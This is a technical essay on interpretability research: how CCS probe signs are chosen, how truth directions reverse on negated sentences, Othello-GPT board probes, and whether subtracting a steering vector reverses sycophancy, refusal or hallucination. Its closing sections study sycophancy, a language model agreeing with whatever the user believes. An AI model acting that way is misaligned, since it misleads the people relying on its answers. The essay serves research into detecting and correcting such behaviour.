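The loss doesn't settle the length of the weights in this example either, just as with logistic regression on separable classes. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that the answer depends only on whether

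w · (h₊ − h₋)

is positive or negative, where w holds the weights and h₊ and h₋ are the two normalised activations. They also warn against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, a probe on the encoder of the UnifiedQA model looked more confident than a probe on its decoder, but the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%.

### How Burns and colleagues chose the sign

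Burns and colleagues scored each probe by calculating its test-set accuracy under both possible labelings of its predictions and reporting the higher one. Under this scoring, CCS averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. The average excludes a sixth model because its training data included most of the datasets.

The main comparison was with zero-shot answering, in which the model chooses between the two answers. Its accuracy was 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced the two answers. This baseline has no free sign, because "Yes" and "No" already have meanings in the model's output. CCS therefore received one bit of information from each test set that the baseline did not. If a coin toss decided the sign, any probe would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

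Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the group where the probe puts the "and" statement is the false group. They say this is possible "in principle" if the model can evaluate such combinations. The direction must also keep the same meaning on the longer sentences, which isn't guaranteed, since some truth directions reverse on negated sentences.

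For a probe with 71% accuracy, choosing the sign that gets most of a few labelled questions right would usually give the correct sign. But CCS is meant for questions that nobody can label, so the labelled questions would have to be easier, and the same sign would have to be correct for the harder ones.

### What happens to chance

Best-of-two scoring replaces an accuracy of a with the larger of a and 1 − a. No score can then fall below 50%, and

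expected score = 50% + average distance between a and 50%.

Most test sets in the CCS experiments had 400 questions. Random guesses on 400 balanced questions differ from 50% accuracy by about two points on average, so scoring them under the better sign gives an expected accuracy of about 52%. The expected accuracy is 52.8% for the one dataset with 200 test questions, and it would be about 59% for a test of 20 questions. The gain of two to three points on the CCS test sets is too small to explain the four-point lead over zero-shot answering.

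However, a probe's answers all depend on one direction, so unlike separate coin tosses, they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a probe is equally likely to score 25% or 75%. Its average accuracy is 50%, but best-of-two scoring raises every 25% to 75%, so the average becomes 75%. Adding test questions reduces the coin-toss effect, but not the inflation that comes from answers being right or wrong together.

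### Random probes that score 75%

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the effect by testing untrained CCS probes with random weights. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. Roger notes that CCS scoring lets researchers swap all predictions when accuracy is below 50%, which uses one bit of information from the test labels.

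Choosing the better sign accounts for the whole rise in the average. The random weights are as likely to be w as −w, and by Fry and colleagues' formula, reversing w reverses every answer. Under a fixed sign, the average accuracy of random probes is therefore 50% for any model and any dataset. A best-of-two average of 75% means that the probes' accuracies were 25 points from 50% on average. This is good evidence that the difference between right and wrong answers is prominent in those activations, but not that an untrained probe can tell which answers are right.

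In a comment on Roger's post, Burns agreed that future work should compare probes with random ones rather than with 50% accuracy, but he doubted that random probes would do so well for most models and datasets. He also objected to Roger's description of the gain from training as not huge, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%, a factor of five.

Fry and colleagues compared CCS with random probes more broadly, also using best-of-two scoring. Across five datasets and four sets of activations, random probes averaged 63.9% and CCS 71.1%, so random probes had about two thirds of CCS's margin over 50%. The gain from training varied widely. CCS led by 20 points on UnifiedQA's decoder, but on GPT-Neo it scored 55.1% and random probes 56.0%. These results confirm Burns's point that the 75% figure does not hold everywhere. They also confirm Roger's point that 50%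 is the wrong baseline, since part of CCS's margin over it is an artefact of the scoring.

### A better sign cannot repair the wrong direction

Choosing the sign helps only if the probe's direction is related to truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-no feature of the questions. The probe sets p₊ to 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and sets p₋ to 1 − p₊, which makes both loss terms zero. The proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can express the feature or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

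In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the Chinchilla model, CCS's accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to about 50%, while many of the trained probes identified the added word perfectly. PCA also found the word. In another experiment, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes mostly predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that such a probe might instead detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match. In either case, a probe with 50% accuracy would still have 50% accuracy if its sign were reversed.

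A third experiment shows how to choose a sign without hiding a reversal. The prompt described a character, Alice, who named the topic of a text correctly unless the text was about a company, when she always answered wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the texts on other topics, then tested the probe on the company texts. Nearly half of the CCS probes did well on the other topics but gave Alice's wrong answers on the company texts. If the researchers had chosen the sign again for the company texts, those probes would have looked accurate.

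### Which claims need the missing bit

The claim that a direction separates right from wrong answers on a given dataset still holds if the sign is flipped for the whole dataset. Burns defended CCS on this basis in his reply, describing it as a clustering method and saying he mostly cared about finding accurate clusters. The original abstract's claim that CCS can answer yes-no questions from unlabelled activations alone requires one more bit of information, the choice of sign, and so does the claim that CCS outperforms zero-shot answering. Burns and colleagues state their scoring rule, so the dependence on sign is declared in both cases.

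Claims that compare different kinds of input need more care. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, and reported that a probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8%. When they put false answers at the start of the prompt, zero-shot accuracy for UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. If the sign is chosen again for each test set, as their general rule implies, these results show that the line still separates the answers, but not that the same end still means "true". Under such a rule, Vicidomini's affirmative truth direction would score above 0.9 on negated sentences too, and the scores would no longer show that it reverses.

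### Sign choices in newer work

Researchers still score unsupervised probes under whichever sign gives the higher AUC, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) do in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They state the rule and include random probes as a baseline. They also train probes on an easy labelled dataset of number comparisons, which fixes the sign in advance, and apply them to harder tasks. On a test of spotting malicious computer commands, a probe trained this way reached an AUC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 with the 8B model. CCS reached 0.75 with the 8B model after training on balanced data, but it had the advantage of a sign chosen after scoring.

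One of their combined methods has a less visible problem. It adds up the scores of many probes or PCA components, each weighted by

e^((AUC on the easy dataset − 0.5) / 0.1),

divided by the total so that the weights sum to 1. A component with an AUC of 0.9 therefore gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with an AUC of 0.1, although the second would be just as good if reversed. Since the sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, the software's choice decides whether a useful component dominates the sum or almost vanishes from it. The description of the method includes no step that orients the components first, so results for the PCA version are a case of undeclared dependence. Reversing every component with an AUC below 0.5 on the easy dataset would remove it.

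In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025), the sign affects what the researchers say about a model's values. They train CCS probes on pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women excel in leadership roles" and "Women are not suited for leadership roles", each followed by "Yes" or "No". They call a pattern safe-aligned if the probe gives high probabilities to agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one, and harm-aligned if it does the opposite. The first and third rows below are their illustrative examples, and the second row reverses the first.

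| Pattern | Safe, "Yes" | Safe, "No" | Harmful, "Yes" | Harmful, "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-aligned | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Safe-aligned, probe reversed | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Harm-aligned | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The reversed safe-aligned pattern is almost the same as the harm-aligned one. Sadiekh and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sign, so calling a model's internal beliefs harm-aligned on this basis depends on a choice they don't state. They also give the harm-aligned example an accuracy of at least 75%, which is possible only if a fully reversed classification counts as correct.

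Their two new measures depend less on the probe's sign. Polar Consistency, which compares agreeing with one statement to rejecting its opposite, does not change when the probe is reversed. The Contradiction Index, which is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements, also stays the same as long as the "Yes" and "No" probabilities for each statement add up to 1. Researchers can therefore compare models on these measures without knowing the sign. To say which statements a model believes, they would have to set the probe's sign using statements whose truth is not in dispute, then check that the sign carries over to statements about social groups.

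## Reversals that depend on context: negation and the player to move

Negation is the best-known cause of context reversals. Some probes score true sentences higher than false ones when the sentences are affirmative, but lower when they contain "not", so neither choice of sign is right for both kinds of sentence.

### Probes that do worse than chance on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA 30b. They used small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, following a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained the probes on labelled sentences from several topics, nearly all of them affirmative, and tested them on a topic left out of training. On scientific facts, probes at three layers were right 81% to 83% of the time.

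Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The probes were right 37–41% of the time. On sentences about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. Five of the six results on negated sentences were below chance. Accuracy rose only to 53–63% when the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test sentences and some negated sentences from the other topic.

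Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not more generally. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would call every negated sentence false and be correct about half the time, so it cannot explain an accuracy of 37%. A better candidate is whether the sentence would be true without its "not". A probe for this feature would give a sentence and its negation the same label, so if it classified 82% of affirmative sentences correctly, it would classify only 18% of their negations correctly. The measured accuracies of 37% to 41% lie between 18% and 50%, as they would if the probes had learned a mixture of features.

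### A general truth direction and one that depends on negation

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They model the activation for a sentence as

activation = topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that depends on polarity. The product τp is +1 exactly when the sentence is true with any "not" removed, so t_P corresponds to the better candidate above.

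For example, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), and set the topic average to zero. The difference in means for the affirmative sentences is then (2, 4), which points along (1, 2).

| Sentence | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| The Sun is a planet | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| The Sun is not a planet | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
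| The Sun is not a star | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The direction fitted on affirmative sentences ranks both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Flipping its sign would correct the negated sentences but make the affirmative ones wrong. The general direction ranks all four correctly.

The lengths of t_G and t_P decide whether a reversal occurs. In this model, true and false affirmative sentences differ along t_G + t_P, and true and false negated ones along t_G − t_P. A direction fitted on affirmative sentences therefore separates the negated ones by an amount proportional to

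(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²,

where the bars stand for length. The order reverses when t_P is longer than t_G. When the two are equally long, the direction gives no information about negated sentences.

Training on both kinds of sentence can recover the general direction. In the example, a least-squares fit of the truth labels to all four activations gives (1, 0), because τp is unrelated to truth when all four forms are equally common. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Bürger's probe as using least squares to find the truth direction, logistic regression to find another direction that predicts whether a sentence is negated, and a final classifier to combine the two scores. The negation score can correct for a constant difference between affirmative and negated sentences, but not for a reversal, because adding the same amount to every negated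 sentence's score doesn't change their order.

*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general direction of this kind on Qwen3-32B and calculated its AUC separately for each kind of sentence, getting 1.0 for both.

### Reading an AUC below 0.5

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, Vicidomini's affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A random true negated sentence therefore outscored a random false one only 7.9% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the scores must depend strongly on truth, with the sign reversed.

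A poorly placed threshold cannot produce this result. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) explains why using signal detection theory, which separates a judge's bias from the judge's ability to tell two classes apart. Bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot move the false sentences above the true ones. Ability is measured by d′, the gap between the two class averages in units of their common standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, Vicidomini's AUC of 0.981 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9, and 0.079 to about −2.0, so the reversed gap is about two thirds as large as the original.

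An AUC slightly below 0.5 may be noise. With 45 true and 45 false sentences, the AUC of an uninformative direction has a standard error of about 0.06. An AUC of 0.45 would be within one standard error of chance, while 0.079 would be almost seven standard errors below it.

Even a very low AUC shows only that the activations contain the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he trades on his own predictions. Likewise, a reversed probe with an AUC of 0.921 on negated sentences does not show that the model uses the reversed score, or that it believes the opposite of what it writes.

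Two common ways of reporting results would hide Vicidomini's reversal. The first is to pool affirmative and negated sentences. If the two groups were the same size and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread and the same midpoint, the pooled AUC would be about 0.58. The direction would then look weak, even though it separates the sentences within each group well. The second is the best-of-two scoring used for CCS, which would turn the AUC of 0.079 into 0.921.

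Mixing affirmative and negated statements also makes it hard to choose the sign in methods that find a line first and orient it afterwards. Vicidomini ran the SVD on affirmative and negated true-false pairs together, without polarity labels. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. Along t_P, the true sentence scores higher than the false one in affirmative pairs and lower in negated pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, a majority vote over the labels is close to a tie, and either sign gets about half the pairs wrong.

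### The layer and the model matter

The reversal can disappear in later layers of a model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". On negated versions, the probes' predictions were reversed in layers 4 to 10, with an AUC near 0, but were accurate in the middle layers.

The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. This fits the rule about lengths, since the reversal occurs where t_P dominates and ends once t_G becomes dominant. The researchers conclude that Bürger's two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the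 model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

They also suggest that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity alone cannot explain an AUC near 0. Every sentence in the negated test set contains "not", so a probe that detected only negation would give them all about the same score and have an AUC of about 0.5. The early layers must already distinguish "Paris" with "France" from "Paris" with "Australia", but they apparently have not yet combined that distinction with the "not".

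Whether probes generalize to negated sentences also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes generalized on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues therefore dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's emphasis on the limits of probing, and argue that weaker models represent truth inconsistently.

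Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if its AUC was above 0.5. AUCs of 0.49 and 0.05 are both failures by this rule, although 0.49 suggests no information and 0.05 a strong reversal. We therefore cannot tell from the number of successful topics whether weaker models lack a representation of truth or have one that reverses. The count might also have been higher at a later layer, since they used layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, close to where t_P and t_G were equally strong in the layer-by-layer study.

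A model's answers can also reverse between contexts. Laubrock fine-tuned a model with and without 2,000 extra examples, each a news text correctly labeled as written by a person or an AI. The extra examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted its judgments of chat messages. The inverted judgments followed those of a probe trained on news texts in the original model. All the labels were correct, so the inversion was not caused by swapping "human" and "AI".

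### A change of sign mistaken for a rotation

Vicidomini has retracted the "truth as phase" interpretation and acknowledged it as an error. It treated an activation's scores along the first and second SVD directions as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, and the phase was that number's angle.

Suppose two true statements have the scores (2, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), and two false ones have (−2, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1). The angles of the true statements are within 3 degrees of 0, and those of the false ones are within 3 degrees of 180. The angle separates the two classes perfectly, but only because the first score changes sign, since the second score has the same values in both classes.

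If truth involved a second dimension, a classifier using both numbers should beat the first number alone. On Vicidomini's 45 curated pairs, the two-number classifier had an AUC of 0.931, against 0.938 for the first number. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, the second number added 0.003 to the AUC. The angle beat the first number on only one of three datasets, a mixture of two sources, by 0.676 to 0.638. An ordinary probe reached 0.841 there, so neither score captured most of the available information. The measured separation between true and false statements was real, but it was wrong to describe it as a rotation.

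The same study found a real rotation between the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences. Vicidomini calculated a difference in means for each group, always subtracting the false mean from the true mean, so both vectors follow the same sign convention. The cosine between them was −0.415, or about 115 degrees. If negation only reversed the sign, the cosine would be −1, and two vectors of equal length would cancel when added, leaving no general truth direction. At 115 degrees they cancel only in part, and their sum is the direction that scored 0.954 on negated sentences.

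### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

In the board game Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs. A move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After it was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

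Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training a probe for each square to predict from the activation whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

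In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reached a different answer after noticing that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when black was to play, and to the opposite colours when white was to play. Nanda trained separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns, and both were nearly perfect. The two probes were nearly negatives of each other, and either one worked well on the other player's turns once he negated it.

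In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained one linear probe on all moves. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
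| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

### Why one coding fails and the other works

Write colour as +1 for black and −1 for white. Let the turn sign be +1 when black is to play and −1 when white is, and let ownership be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

colour = ownership × turn sign.

Suppose the activation contains two numbers, the ownership of one disc and the turn sign. There are four possible positions.

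| Disc | Player to move | Activation (ownership, turn sign) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | (1, 1) | 1 |
| White | Black | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Black | White | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| White | White | (1, −1) | −1 |

A linear probe for ownership needs only the weights (1, 0), and it gets all four positions right.

No linear probe can do the same for colour. Its score would be w₁ × ownership + w₂ × turn sign + b. The two black discs have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the weighted terms cancel and the scores add up to 2b. The scores for the two white discs also add up to 2b. To classify every disc correctly, the probe would need positive scores for black and negative scores for white, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four discs correctly.

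The weights (1, 0) give the correct colour for both discs when black is to play and the wrong colour for both when white is. The AUC for colour is therefore 1 on black's turns, 0 on white's turns and 0.5 overall. Reversing the probe to (−1, 0) swaps the AUCs for black's and white's turns but leaves the overall AUC at 0.5.

A nonlinear probe can calculate the colour from the same two numbers, for instance as

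|ownership + turn sign| − 1,

which gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 for the four rows. Two hidden units are enough, one for the positive part of the sum and one for the negative part. Nanda guessed that Li's nonlinear probes had learned something like this. If so, the nonlinear step was in the probe, and the network's own representation was linear.

Negated sentences cause the same problem in the early layers of a language model. The main direction there tracks whether a sentence would be true without its "not", so a probe must multiply that value by the sentence's polarity to get the truth. By the middle layers, the language model has done this multiplication, and a linear probe can read truth along t_G. Othello-GPT doesn't seem to do the equivalent multiplication for colour.

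### What the black and white probes were reading

Linear probes for black and white did better than chance partly because they detected which squares were empty. It also helped that many discs still have the colour they had when a player placed them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether these probes recovered anything more. The study first predicted each square from a record of who had placed a disc where, ignoring all flips, and then added the network's activations. Only the probes for mine and theirs recovered the part of the board that depends on working out the flips. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.180 for mine and theirs labels, but changed it by −0.001 for black and white.

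*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board. It trained a linear probe that reached 99.4% accuracy, removed that probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three classes.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses ownership to choose its moves. They added the "mine" or "yours" vector for a square to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.723 without the change to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 with Li's more complicated method. The same "mine" vector makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns.

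Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes for black and white perform poorly. But their conclusion about the form of the board representation was shown to be an artefact of the labels, which reversed the meaning of ownership on every other move. Reversing the fitted vectors would not have fixed this, because the sign has to change with the turn. Martin Wattenberg co-authored both this paper and the later one by Nanda and colleagues, which presents its results as adding to the earlier work, not contradicting it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the choice of labels to "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a person looking at the board, but Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and swapping all the colours along with the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

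## Whether the opposite vector produces the opposite behaviour

A sycophantic language model tends to agree with whatever the user believes. If adding a steering vector v makes a model more sycophantic, we might expect subtracting v to make it less so. That expectation rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Adding v raises the behaviour.
2. The response is close to linear, so equal steps along v in either direction change the behaviour by equal amounts.

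If both premises are true, subtracting v lowers the behaviour by as much as adding it raises it. Experiments that only add v can establish the first premise, but the second must be tested separately.

### Small steps and large ones

Let f(α) be the measured behaviour when researchers add v with coefficient α. Near zero,

f(α) ≈ f(0) + aα + bα²,

where a is the slope at zero and b describes the curvature. Reversing the sign of α reverses the term aα but leaves bα² unchanged. For small steps α² is tiny, so the first term dominates and −v has almost exactly the opposite effect to v. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1 change the behaviour by +0.095 and −0.105. Coefficients of 1 and −1 change it by +0.5 and −1.5, and at 2 and −2 the changes are 0 and −4.

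The second premise therefore holds for small enough steps, unless the slope is zero. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that this local linearity is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough range. The hypothesis predicts that a direction keeps its effect over larger distances and on new kinds of input.

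Researchers usually steer with large steps because they want a visible change in the output. One problem with large steps is saturation, which can make adding v and subtracting v change a probability by different amounts. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer to a two-option question with probability 0.70, and v changes the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) by 1. Adding v raises the probability to 0.86, and subtracting it lowers the probability to 0.46. The rise is 0.16 and the fall is 0.24, even though the logits respond linearly. From a starting probability of 0.90, the rise is 0.06 and the fall is 0.13.

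Large steps can also damage the output. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Pacifist. At a coefficient of 500, the Pacifist vector made Qwen 3 32B repeat the phrase "the truth that is the truth". A model that damaged chooses between two answers more or less at random. Qwen's sycophancy rate was 84% before steering, so damage lowers it towards 50% whichever sign the researcher uses. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, collect earlier evidence of such damage, including a finding that people and GPT-4 rated open-ended text as lower in quality at large steering strengths.

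Random vectors can be used to estimate how much of a steering effect does not depend on the vector's sign. Kelkar and colleagues added ten of them to each model with positive and negative coefficients of the same size. Averaging the results for a vector and its opposite cancels the linear term and leaves the curvature. Their sycophancy score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer, and it was 3.00 for unsteered Qwen. The random vectors lowered it by an average of 0.76 at +200 and 1.10 at −200. The mean of these two falls, about 0.93, estimates the effect that does not depend on sign. A difference-in-means vector built specifically for sycophancy lowered the score by 1.97 at −200. About half of that fall could therefore come from perturbing the activations in any direction, and Kelkar and colleagues also warn that part of the effect on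 Qwen may be non-specific. On Gemma 2 27B, the sign-independent fall was only about 0.19, compared with 0.88 for the sycophancy vector.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Increasing a steering vector's coefficient can make the intended behaviour less likely on some inputs, much as truth probes reverse on negated sentences. Tan and colleagues documented this in 2024 on two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that showed a behaviour, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and one that didn't. For each set they computed a difference-in-means vector, added it with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other. They fitted a line to the seven results and called its slope the steerability.

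A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect, and Tan's group calls questions with negative slopes anti-steerable. Every behaviour had some of these questions, and in several datasets they made up almost half. In some of the hard-to-steer datasets, the slopes formed two clusters, one of them below zero.

The format of the answers is part of the explanation. The researchers had balanced the data so that "Yes" and "No", and the letters A and B, stood for the behaviour equally often. Even so, the models were easier to steer when the answer showing the behaviour was a particular word or letter, which varied by dataset. This can produce reversals. For example, a vector that only pushes the model towards "Yes" raises the behaviour on the half of the questions where "Yes" shows it and lowers it on the other half, and reversing the vector swaps the two halves. These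 formatting effects explained a large share of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

Changing the training prompts does not remove the problem. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt on 36 of these datasets, again with Llama 2 7B Chat. The types differed in whether the prompt contained the answer, whether it included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it began with five worked examples. For each dataset and prompt type, the researchers computed a steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, mostly with a coefficient of 1.

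| Group of test questions | Share that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| All questions | About one third |
| By prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| By dataset | 3% to 50% |
| Six least steerable datasets | Around half |

All seven prompt types raised the average logit difference across the datasets, and none was clearly better than the rest. Some prompt types lowered it on the six least steerable datasets. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* has the same lead author and a very similar set-up. It attributes the failures to using a constant shift for behaviours that the model does not represent along a single line.

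If each question responded linearly, reversing the vector would not help, because the two thirds that had moved the right way would then move the wrong way. Braun and colleagues do not report the effect of subtracting v, so their shares describe only what happened when they added it. A question that moved the wrong way under addition may move the right way under subtraction, or it may move the wrong way again.

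### What an average or a slope can hide

Suppose adding v moves 60% of inputs up by one unit and 40% down by one unit. The mean effect is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2.

Suppose adding v raises the behaviour score by 0.2 on average but lowers it on 40% of inputs. If the responses are linear, subtracting v lowers the average by 0.2 but raises the score on those same inputs. These inputs therefore move the wrong way in both experiments, down when the researcher wants more of the behaviour and up when the researcher wants less. The averages still appear to confirm that the opposite vector has the opposite effect, because they would be the same if every input had moved by 0.2 in the intended direction.

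Comparing only the two ends can hide the fact that a vector works mostly in one direction. Suppose a behaviour's rate is 0.40 at a coefficient of −1, 0.70 without steering and 0.72 at +1. The difference between the ends is 0.32, which looks like strong control, but subtracting v accounts for 0.30 of it and adding v for 0.02. The vector is therefore useful for reducing the behaviour but almost useless for increasing it.

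The slope that Tan's group used has the same weakness. For their seven coefficients, the least-squares slope works out as

slope = [0.5 × D(0.5) + D(1) + 1.5 × D(1.5)] / 7,

where D(λ) = f(λ) − f(−λ). The unsteered result f(0) does not appear, so the slope cannot show how much of the change came from each side. A question whose score moves by one unit per unit of coefficient in both directions has a slope of 1. So does a question whose score falls by two units per unit when v is subtracted and stays put when v is added. A question whose score rises equally under both signs has a slope of zero, the same as one that does not respond at all.

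The two studies also define the share of questions that move the wrong way differently. Braun's group compared a coefficient of 1 with no steering, so a question whose score falls whether v is added or subtracted counts as moving the wrong way. Under the slope definition, the same question can count as a success if its score falls further when v is subtracted.

### Gains measured separately for each sign

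Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, published in November, keeps the two sides apart. If B(α) is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, then

gain from adding = B(α) − B(0), for α > 0,

gain from subtracting = B(0) − B(α), for α < 0.

Both gains are positive when steering works as intended. In the example with rates of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.72, they are 0.02 and 0.30.

Raj studied seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and sign, Raj chose the coefficient that gave the largest gain while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit, then fixed it before the final test. Raj chose the layer with the largest sum of the two gains, which can favour a layer that works well for only one sign. For example, a layer with gains of 0.30 and 0.02 would be chosen over one with 0.15 and 0.15.

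Subtracting a sycophancy vector had a larger average effect than adding it. In one experiment, Raj built vectors from questions about either language-technology research or politics, giving eight combinations of model and subject, each tested with both signs. On further questions about the same subject, subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.073 on average, while adding it raised the probability by 0.012. The 95% confidence interval for the size of the drop lay above zero in seven of the eight cases, and the interval for the rise did so in two. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where subtracting the research vector lowered the probability by 0.264 and adding it raised the probability by 0.023. When Raj tested each vector on the other subject, subtraction lowered the probability by 0.036 on average and addition raised it by 0.009.

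Saturation could explain some of this gap if the models already favoured the sycophantic answer. The coefficients for the two signs could also differ in size, since Raj chose them separately. Subtraction does not always have the larger effect, since the hallucination vectors had average gains of 0.042 from subtraction and 0.046 from addition on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

Raj also had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, without knowing how the answer had been steered. The last two columns below separate the part of each result that reverses with the sign (half the difference between the scores for the two signs) from the part that does not (the average of those two scores minus the unsteered score).

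| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Part that reverses | Part that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The split is rough because the two coefficients may differ in size, but it shows why the three behaviours look different. The part of the effect that does not depend on the sign is about equally large in all three. For sycophancy, it is much smaller than the part that reverses, so the vector works in both directions, though better in one. For refusal, it is larger than the part that reverses, and the score falls with either sign. For hallucination, nothing reverses, and both signs make the answers worse. Adding a vector of this size in either direction may make the models less accurate.

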